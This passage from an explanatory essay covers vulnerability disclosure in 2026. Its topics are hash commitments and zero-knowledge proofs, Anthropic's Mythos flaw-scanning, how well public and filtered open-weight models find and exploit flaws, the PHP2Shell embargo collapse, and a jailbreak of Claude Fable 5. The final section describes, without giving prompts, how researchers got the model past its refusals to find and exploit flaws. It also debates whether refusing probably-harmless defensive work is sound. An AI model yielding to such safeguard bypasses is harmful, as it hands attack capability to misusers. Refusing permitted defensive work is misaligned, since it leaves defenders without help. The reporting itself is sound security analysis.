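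### Proving a secret without telling it

Outsiders could not check most of what Anthropic said it had found, because the flaws had no patches yet. Kaminsky faced similar doubts in 2008 and convinced two sceptics by telling them the details in confidence, but nobody can do that for thousands of flaws. Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details for many of the flaws.

Verdult and colleagues published the same kind of fingerprint of their blocked paper on the Megamos chip. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, for example one of 256 bits. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the number to the file, or to find a second file that gives the same number. The finder publishes the hash now and the report after the patch. Anyone can then hash the report and check that the numbers match.

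Before hashing the report, the finder adds a long string of random characters to it, which is revealed later. Otherwise, an attacker might be able to work out the report from its hash. For example, if a program has 10,000 files and the report is a single sentence naming the file that contains the flaw, an attacker could hash all 10,000 possible sentences in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

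A hash does not show that the report is true, because someone could publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct one. Until the patches came out, readers of Anthropic's announcement knew only that the company had written something down.

A zero-knowledge proof does more, because it convinces people that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a ring-shaped corridor has a single entrance and a locked door halfway round, and Ana says she has the key. She walks in alone and goes left or right. A sceptic then comes to the entrance and calls out which side she should return from. If she has the key, she can always do it, going through the door if necessary. If she doesn't, she succeeds only when she happens to have chosen that side, which is half the time. If she succeeds in 20 rounds out of 20, the sceptic can be confident that she has the key, without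 learning anything about its shape, because a bluffer would have only a 1 in 2^20 chance of doing so, or about one in a million.

Google used a computerised version of this kind of proof in March 2026. Its researchers had designed a circuit (a sequence of operations for a quantum computer) that could break the elliptic-curve cryptography protecting Bitcoin and many other systems. They estimated that the attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory. That number was worryingly small. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the proof let outsiders verify the estimates without seeing the circuits.

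Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which seemed to show a much better circuit. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company had exploited flaws in the program Google used to produce its proof, and had no such circuit. Google repaired the program, and its scientific results were unaffected. If Google had published its circuit, experts could have checked it directly, but because it was hidden, they had to trust the software.

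By June other people had reproduced Google's circuits and improved on them, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), so the secret lasted about two months. Everyone knew from Google's published estimates how small a circuit to aim for. Keeping the design secret probably prevented no attacks, since nobody then had a quantum computer large enough to run it. The proof was still useful because it gave defenders good evidence of how soon they need to replace their cryptography, and they could act on that without the circuit. A similar proof would have been less useful for Ana's document reader, since the company cannot fix a flaw it has not seen.

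### More flaws than repairs

Anthropic followed the usual timetable for the flaws themselves. It would publish details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one came sooner. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

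Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how far it had got with the serious flaws in them.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the project's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

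The 530 reports include 175 flaws that Anthropic passed on without checking them, at the maintainers' request. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic pointed out that the 90 days were not over yet and that some projects fix flaws without announcing it.

The 75 patches covered about 14 percent of the reported flaws, and the true share was probably somewhat higher because of the unannounced fixes. But Anthropic knew of another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported, so somebody had to guard a list of more than a thousand unrepaired flaws.

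A publication deadline does little to help volunteers who have more reports than they have time to handle. Companies with paid staff coped better. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that then used a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to customers working on their own code. In August, it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

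### What the big companies gained

Mosk compared the large American firms in Glasswing with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the excluded firms. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent to about 0.5 percent. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell only because the firms disclosed more flaws. For example, if a group of firms used to disclose 1,000 flaws and now discloses 2,800, and attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share falls by about two thirds. The result is still reassuring, since the honeypot studies of the 2000s gave reason to fear that so many new disclosures would set off more attacks. The benefit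 may also come later, if some of the repaired flaws are ones that attackers would have found next year. Mosk could not see whether users had installed the patches.

Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The change hurt people who had spent years learning one company's software, but it moved their effort to products that Mythos had not been used on. The excluded firms include Huawei and Lenovo, and a flaw in their products puts customers in many other countries at risk.

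### Whether other models could find the same flaws

Keeping Mythos Preview private protected very little if cheap public models could already do what it did. Two groups tested whether they could, using the flaws that Anthropic had made public. AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws, published its results in April. In that test, described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave small, cheap models the part of the program that contained the flaw and asked them to assess it. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave models a whole file, usually several thousand lines long, with no hint about what was wrong.

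| Test | What the models saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fort, FreeBSD flaw | The flawed function | 8 of 8 models found it |
| Fort, OpenBSD flaw | The relevant code | 1 of 8 explained it fully |
| Fort, FreeBSD after repair | The patched function | False alarm in 12 of 18 runs |
| David and Gervais, six flaws | The whole file | 6 of 54 attempts succeeded |

Fort concluded from the first two tests that the advantage came from the system that chooses which code a model examines and checks its answers. Comparing models to detectives, he argued that a thousand adequate ones searching everywhere would find more than one brilliant one who has to guess where to look. The Decoder agreed that Anthropic's model was much less clearly separated from public ones than the company's announcement implied.

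The third test, which Fort added after a reader's suggestion, weakens this considerably. Most of the models that found the FreeBSD flaw also reported a flaw in the repaired code. Suppose one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw and a model gives false alarms on two thirds of the rest. It will raise about 667 alarms, only one of them real. The false-alarm rate would presumably be lower for ordinary code, which looks less suspicious than a newly repaired function. But an attacker or defender without a good way to check the alarms would waste a lot of time. Fort's answer is that a good system does this checking. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that his company's system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

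The low success rate in the fourth test is less reassuring than it looks. GPT-5.5, a publicly available OpenAI model, found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and one of the FFmpeg flaws in two of three. The other two models had one success between them, but both models were old. The one labelled Claude Opus 4.7 had a version code from May 2025, and the open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, dated from July 2025. The test also stopped each stage of an attempt after 15 minutes, whereas an attacker can keep trying for weeks. So public models could find some of these flaws in the spring of 2026, at least when told which file to read.

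Building exploits was harder. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, Mosk gives scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time. This ability had worried Anthropic most, so the company had a real reason to withhold the model, though its lead was not enormous.

The most useful estimate of how long such a lead lasts comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, open-weight models would match it between August and early November. AISI warned against this kind of forecast because Mythos Preview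 and GPT-5.5 had been unusually large jumps. It also described the gap as time for defenders to prepare, which Glasswing was meant to give them.

The first check came within weeks, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, tested whether the model could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran its own commands, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview had completed it in three of ten. The open-weight model was well behind after three months, but not hopelessly so, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

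### Removing the skill instead of withholding the model

Moonshot tried a different precaution with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 it promised to publish the weights by 4 November, having removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company removed this material at two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. It also trained a version with the material left in to measure the difference.

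Both versions had to build working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Linux, with up to three attempts at each. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the filtered one 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older K3 had solved 33.3 percent. Training had raised the score by 57.2 points, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the ability apparently came from learning to program well, a skill the company did not want to remove.

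The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, which might deter an unskilled attacker. But by Moonshot's own figures, a rival open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 percent, so an attacker could download that one instead. Anybody with enough computing power could also train K3.1 Pro on the material that was filtered out. Moonshot said it wanted only to keep an open-weight model from pushing hacking ability beyond what was already available, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If that is right, releasing it gives attackers little ability they could not get elsewhere, though nobody can monitor how they use it or take it back.

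### HAWK

Some of what Mythos Preview found was safe to publish immediately. One example is an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and specialists had examined it for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, which is measured in bits. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2^128 steps. Breaking one with 64 bits takes 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

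Anthropic published the attack in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so attackers had no target and the designers could eliminate the flaw by abandoning the scheme. They could do this because they had published the design for others to attack before anyone depended on it. NXP had kept the Mifare cipher secret, and outsiders examined it only after the cards were in use.

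## PHP2Shell and the embargoes that failed in 2026

HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme because nobody was using it. PHP's maintainers didn't have that option when researchers reported a critical flaw in August 2026, because an estimated 70 percent of websites run on PHP, a free programming language. They kept the flaw secret for ten weeks while they wrote a fix, but then it came out in several places within a day. One company in the embargo released the fix early, partly because an AI model had found the flaw so easily for the company.

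### A flaw without a deadline

In 2024, PHP had its first outside security audit in years. While fixing one of the auditors' findings, a developer noticed signs of another problem, in how PHP handles requests that run out of memory. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), people could imagine an exploit at the time, but nobody found a way to build one.

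The security team drafted several fixes and disliked all of them. Some would have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to knock servers offline, or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team worked by consensus and was afraid of shipping the wrong fix, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed the team's decision-making and lack of resources.

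Nobody had really chosen to keep the flaw secret. The project had found it internally, so no outside finder was waiting with a publication date. Flaws reported to CERT/CC in the 1990s had stayed open for much the same reason. A deadline would probably have forced the team to choose between the unattractive repairs. The team understandably put clearer problems first, since in 2024 the flaw was only a suspicion, but leaving it alone was safe only as long as nobody else could turn it into an attack.

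### Ten weeks of quiet

Earlier in 2026, the Foundation had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos and got the project into Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for finding flaws in important software. Under the programme, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July. On 11 August it reported that an outsider could run commands on a PHP server without logging in (remote code execution, or RCE). The cause was the memory problem from 2024. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Wiz, another security company, sent further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI sent more on 18 September.

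Nobody is known to have worked out the attack in the two years after the first signs, but then three teams reported the problem within a fortnight. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so it is less surprising that they both found it. Even so, the 2017 rediscovery rates, measured in percent per year, would have been a very poor guide to how long this secret was safe.

The Foundation's security developers now made the repair their top priority. In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) wrote that the repair touched 390 files because the same mistaken assumption appeared throughout PHP's code. The developers opened the proposed change on 25 September and finished it on 18 October. They also had to fix a second, related flaw, and the two flaws together became known as PHP2Shell.

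Many people had to know about the vulnerabilities during the embargo. Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes with PHP's security team, explained in an interview that the project publishes only source code (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*). Most users get PHP from distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which have to build and test their own packages. The team also helped coordinate repairs for old versions that PHP no longer supports. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud hosts, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters to protect websites that would be slow to patch.

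Nils Adermann, a board member of the Foundation, said close to 100 vendors were in the embargo. If each of 100 vendors has a 1 percent chance of revealing something, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one will. Art Manion has seen very few leaks in 30 years, which suggests that the chance per organisation used to be far below 1 percent. But he was talking about leaks that revealed something to people who could use it, and by October 2026 such people needed very little information.

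### How the secret came out

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher hints to the company Chainguard that something is coming in PHP |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard ships the repair |
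| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| 22 October | The original release date |

One of the first public leaks came from a user of the forum Hacker News, who posted the two reference numbers to warn people who follow PHP's regular release cycle that the next release was urgent. In Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the user apologised and said they had not known about any embargo. The post came down, but screenshots spread. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, but acknowledged that "we were all supposed to wait" until Thursday.

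*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no technical details leaked at that point. The rumours gave the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0, when the real score was 9.2. They were right about the danger but gave poor advice on how to respond. Daubois found that the most repeated suggestion, to switch off a particular setting, applied to the second flaw and did nothing about the first. None of the write-ups he read mentioned the stopgap that PHP's own advisory put first. Several pictures of supposed exploits were also misleading. Dusch checked some and found that the exploits worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

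So administrators were frightened and badly informed, while attackers had learned that PHP was worth searching. The Foundation announced the release early and moved it up from 22 to 21 October. It did not release the patches at once because distributors were still packaging them, and many users would have had no easy way to install the fix.

That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against several targets. It deleted the video, but copies were already circulating. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reported that the Foundation believed the video had revealed more about the flaws and sped up other people's attempts to build exploits.

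Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, deliberately broke the embargo. Like other distributors, it had received the patch in advance. It published packages containing the fix 6 hours and 19 minutes before the coordinated release. Anyone could download them, but most PHP users get their packages elsewhere and had to wait. The Foundation complained that attackers could study the fix in the meantime, and that Chainguard had "disregarded weeks of work by many parties".

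### Had the attacks already begun?

Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the decision in a post, which *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) summarised the next day. Lorenc wrote that by Tuesday night several security vendors in the group had confirmed seeing exploits used against real systems. He argued that the usual rules of coordinated disclosure allow early release once that happens. He also pointed to how much had already leaked and how little effort his own team had needed to find the flaw and build an exploit.

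Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that this was false. The vendors had reported people "probing, trying to exploit", he wrote, and nobody had confirmed a working exploit. He said the embargo's members had repeatedly reviewed it as new information arrived. He also said Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc said he had notified the group immediately. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc told the wider group of vendors but not PHP's developers, though neither man said exactly whom Lorenc told or when.

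Amazon's record complicates the Foundation's position. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that Amazon had seen an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) gave the same date, 17 October, and reported that mass activity began shortly after the patches came out.

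The attempt may have failed, so the Foundation could be right that nobody had a functional exploit before the release. But the attempt came three days before the public leak. Whoever made it had presumably found the flaw independently, heard about it from someone in the embargo, or was in the embargo and testing. In the first two cases, someone outside the embargo knew about the flaw by 17 October, even if the attempt failed.

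Barnes objected that somebody is always probing, so an embargo could never last if probing were enough to end it. That objection is fair for the ordinary probes that every website receives, but weaker for probes aimed at the secret flaw, because those are evidence about what attackers know. The embargo's members needed to agree beforehand on what kind of evidence would end it, and to let PHP's developers make the decision. Without such an agreement, a company that is sure it sees an attack will follow its own judgment.

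I would expect the early shipment to have done less harm than the Foundation feared, given how hard these flaws were to exploit.

 

About five days after the release, when the patches and official advisories were public, the security analyst Sanabria wrote that none of the publicly available exploits seemed to work yet. If nobody could publish a working exploit in five days with the full source code, six extra hours with Chainguard's packages probably made little difference. However, criminals do not publish their exploits, so this comparison leaves them out.

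### What the flaws did

Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October because of the flaws. InfoQ said operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had arrived.

Greig cited a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15 percent, ran versions too old to receive a patch from the PHP project, and only 85,000 had been running the latest version before the emergency. These figures include machines that are not vulnerable. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

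Even so, the mass break-ins that people feared do not seem to have happened in the first weeks. Sanabria cited evidence of exploitation in honeypots but had seen no evidence of a breach. He thought this was partly luck, since the flaws were very hard to exploit, and partly because Calif and Trail of Bits had kept their working exploits private. He expected that someone else would probably build one eventually. On 30 October, Whittaker (2026) also judged in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that a wave of mass hacks had been largely averted.

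The headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, is much more alarming, describing a new chained exploit that "ravages servers". It appeared on 4 November, after the calmer accounts, so it could reflect a real change. But a month later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, still asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria", which would be an odd question if attackers had ravaged a large share of the world's servers.

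The repair was also incomplete. On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of those patches dealt with a gap in the PHP2Shell fix. Dusch had warned in October that the same mistake could appear in many places and that missing one would mean another release. An attacker who studied the October patch closely might have noticed the gap first.

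### Why a hint is enough

The most important event for the future of embargoes came before any of the public leaks, when an AI model reportedly found the flaw without being given the details. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, by Lorenc's account, his team gave a leading model a basic instruction to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. Chainguard received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

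Lorenc's story is believable, even though it helped his defence to make the flaw sound easy to find. Three other teams had found the same cause in August with no hint beyond a decision to look at PHP. Moussouris concluded that "a hint is a disclosure in skilled hands."

A hint is valuable because it helps people decide where to search. Suppose it costs $2,000 to have an AI model search one large program thoroughly, and one program in 500 contains a flaw this serious. Someone who searches programs at random will spend about $1 million for each such flaw. Someone who has heard that a critical PHP patch is coming will spend $2,000 searching PHP. The hint also helps when the model returns a list of suspicious places, most of them false alarms, because a searcher who knows that at least one is real has a good reason to keep checking.

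In 2008, Halvar Flake similarly guessed Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw from the announcement and some background reading. Few people could have done that, but in 2026 anyone with access to a leading model and enough skill to check its answers could use a hint about PHP.

An older experiment shows how quickly this changed. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 15 publicly known flaws. It exploited 13 of them (87 percent) when given the official description of each flaw, but only one (7 percent) without the descriptions. The other models they tried exploited none. At the time, it was reasonable to conclude that withholding the description removed most of the danger.

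By 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was exploiting flaws that nobody had described, and even the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro could exploit most of the known flaws in Moonshot's test. The tests differ too much to compare exactly, but in 2024 an AI model usually needed a description of the flaw, whereas in Chainguard's case the name of the program was enough.

Finding a flaw is still easier than building a reliable attack on it, as the failed public exploits for PHP showed. A hint therefore does not immediately endanger every user, but it does mean that the people running an embargo can no longer assume outsiders know nothing just because the details have not leaked.

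### Repairs that anyone can watch

Open-source developers have particular trouble avoiding hints because they often write repairs in public. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, opened a public fix for a flaw in cohttp, a component that handles web traffic for OCaml programs. About ten minutes later he saw probes. They may have been unrelated to the fix, since automated scanners visit every server on the internet. But a program that monitors public code could use an AI model to recognize a security fix well within ten minutes.

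The Linux flaw Copy Fail became public in April 2026 and prompted researchers to look for similar mistakes nearby. One of them found a second Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, and someone else reported the same problem within nine hours. Linux distributors were supposed to have five days in May to prepare patches under an embargo, but the embargo failed when another person published first.

At the rediscovery rate of 12.7 percent a year that Herr and colleagues measured in 2017, the chance of a second report in any given nine-hour period is about 1 in 7,000. The Dirty Frag reports were therefore very unlikely to be an ordinary coincidence. After Copy Fail, everyone knew where to look, and many had similar tools. Someone who finds a flaw similar to a recently publicized one should assume that others are already writing reports about it.

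Google's figures on how soon attackers exploit flaws are easy to misread, though they seem to support the same conclusion. Its Mandiant division measures "time to exploit", the average number of days between a patch and the first known attack. The average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019. Mandiant's estimate for 2025, reported in 2026, was minus seven days.

The average can be negative because it includes zero-days. If attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the average is minus seven, even though users of the second product had more than two weeks to install the patch. The measure also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited. An average of minus seven therefore does not mean that attackers typically exploit a flaw a week before its maker fixes it. The measure is good evidence that attackers are using more zero-days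 or exploiting flaws sooner after a patch, but it cannot show which.

### Whether to keep embargoes

Some developers, including longtime Linux developer Willy Tarreau, would stop using embargoes for flaws that people find with AI. The argument is that if one person can find a flaw with a widely available model, others can too, so an embargo mostly hides it from people who could help fix it. Public reports would also reduce the work spent on duplicates. PHP's security team had published 15 flaws since July and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

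PHP offers a small test of this idea. Two days after the October patches, a related flaw became public before a patch was available. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the fix was expected on 19 November, so users were exposed for 27 days. They could protect themselves by changing one setting, and Dusch thought the flaw was minor because an attack needed very particular conditions. Publishing early is tolerable in a case like that. The main PHP2Shell flaw was far more dangerous, and its stopgap was imperfect. If Calif had published in August, millions of websites would have depended on that stopgap for ten weeks.

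Others want to keep embargoes but shorten them. The researcher Himanshu Anand has argued that 90 days is too long now that several people may find the same flaw within weeks, and Google's Project Zero plans to cut its deadline to 30 days by 2028. For PHP, a 30-day deadline counted from Calif's report would have expired on 10 September, 15 days before the developers opened their proposed change. A 60-day deadline would have expired on 10 October, eight days before they finished. The repair was hard, and they were already working on it full time, eventually through weekends, so a shorter deadline would probably have led to a worse patch or none. PHP would have been an obvious candidate for one of Project Zero's rare exceptions.

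A deadline would have been much more useful in 2024, when the team had time but no reason to decide. The Foundation now lets the security team decide by majority vote, and says a fix stalled by hard choices would reach its leadership much sooner than before.

Red Hat and Space Rogue, a veteran of the hacker group L0pht, want to keep embargoes and punish those who break them. The obvious penalty is to stop giving the offender advance notice. That might well deter a company like Chainguard, whose customers expect quick patches. But it would also leave those customers unprotected on the day of the next release, and the excluded company, having promised nothing, could find the flaw itself and publish whenever it liked. The penalty would not have stopped the forum user, who had made no promise, and would have done little to stop Calif, which already knew about the flaw because it had found it.

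Moussouris, who helped Kaminsky gather the companies for the 2008 embargo, thinks these troubles are mostly old ones "with AI sprinkles on top". Somebody published the DNS details by accident then too, and adding parties has always made a leak more likely. She is right about how people behaved, but a small slip now gives away more. In 2008 the details stayed secret for 13 days after the patches, even though everyone knew that DNS had a serious flaw, whereas in 2026 one company worked out the PHP flaw within a night of hearing that it existed.

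That is a reason to be more careful about who hears what, and when. The developers writing a fix may need months, but distributors mostly need the finished patch and a few days to package it. Four days before the planned release, on 18 October, PHP's final code was ready, so there was some room to tell the widest group less before that date. This would not have stopped the original researcher from dropping a hint, but fewer other people would have known enough to do the same.

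Moussouris expects many more disclosures of this kind as people use AI to audit the same basic software. The PHP Foundation could pay developers to drop all other work for ten weeks. Many other components that websites depend on have one or two volunteers, who would have to write the fix in their evenings while getting a hundred companies to keep the flaw secret.

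## The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, for a new model called Claude Fable 5. People who read the report disagreed about whether the jailbreak was dangerous at all, whereas nobody who had seen the details of PHP2Shell doubted that it was critical. The US government took the jailbreak seriously enough to issue an order that left all the model's users without access for nearly three weeks.

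### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards to stop people from using its hacking abilities.

Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that another source told Politico the government had asked Amazon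 for feedback on the model.

At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a company source told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. The shutdown included Mythos 5, although the Amazon report was about Fable's safeguards.

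The order was a confidential letter to one company, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about foreign military intelligence but did not explain which military uses the models enabled. The letter also treated access to a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions since 2009, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

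On 26 June the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

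### Two accounts of the same Friday

| | Officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway | The government had approved the launch |
| On 12 June | They spent hours asking for a fix or a withdrawal, and the company refused | It got 90 minutes and no details, and never refused to fix anything |
| What the jailbreak opened | The full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | Routine defensive work |

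Most of the officials spoke anonymously, but David Sacks, a White House adviser, said on the record that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Both accounts of that Friday could be partly true. Politico reported that Amodei argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. An official who wanted the model withdrawn would probably have heard that as a refusal.

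Anthropic's account of the approval changed slightly. A source close to the company first told Axios that the government had known about the launch and had not objected. Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic made the stronger claim that it had received explicit approval.

The government's best on-record explanation came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, appeared before a House committee. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that no other departments had formally reviewed it, and said that assessing models was the job of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were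 extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to tell what the evaluation behind the order had found. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, which may explain the hurry. Semafor could not find out what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

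### How serious was it?

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

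This is good evidence that an attacker could have got everything in the report elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what other people could do with the technique, because the flaws were easy. A strong model and a weak one might both find all of 20 simple flaws, but on 20 very difficult flaws the strong model might find 12 and the weak one none. Finding out whether the jailbreak unlocked the abilities that made Mythos dangerous required testing it on flaws that only Mythos could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published account does not describe a test of that kind.

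Officials worried about what else might get past the safeguards. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. On that view, it mattered little that GPT-5.5 could do the same exercises. If American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign spies presumably could too, and they would not stop at simple flaws. That fear is reasonable, but it supports an order only if the technique worked on harder tasks, and the government has never published evidence that it did.

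Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full abilities of the more advanced model. Axios had reported that at least five other companies called officials, but not what they had found. Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak.

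Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, sided with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 at first refused to help, but did the work when they changed their approach. They still needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She denied that this was a bypass and thought it was exactly the work defenders need a model to do.

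That last claim goes too far. In *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she told the Washington Examiner that the researchers were trying to get past Fable's guardrails so that the underlying Mythos model would find flaws. They got the model to do something it had just refused to do, which is a jailbreak even if the refusal was a mistake. Her argument that the refusal protected very little is stronger.

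Anthropic's explanation is similar. It makes its safeguards block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls these extra refusals a safety margin. Anthropic thinks the Amazon technique only got requests within that margin past the safeguards. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before the launch without finding one, and nobody had reported one by 30 June.

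### What outsiders could judge

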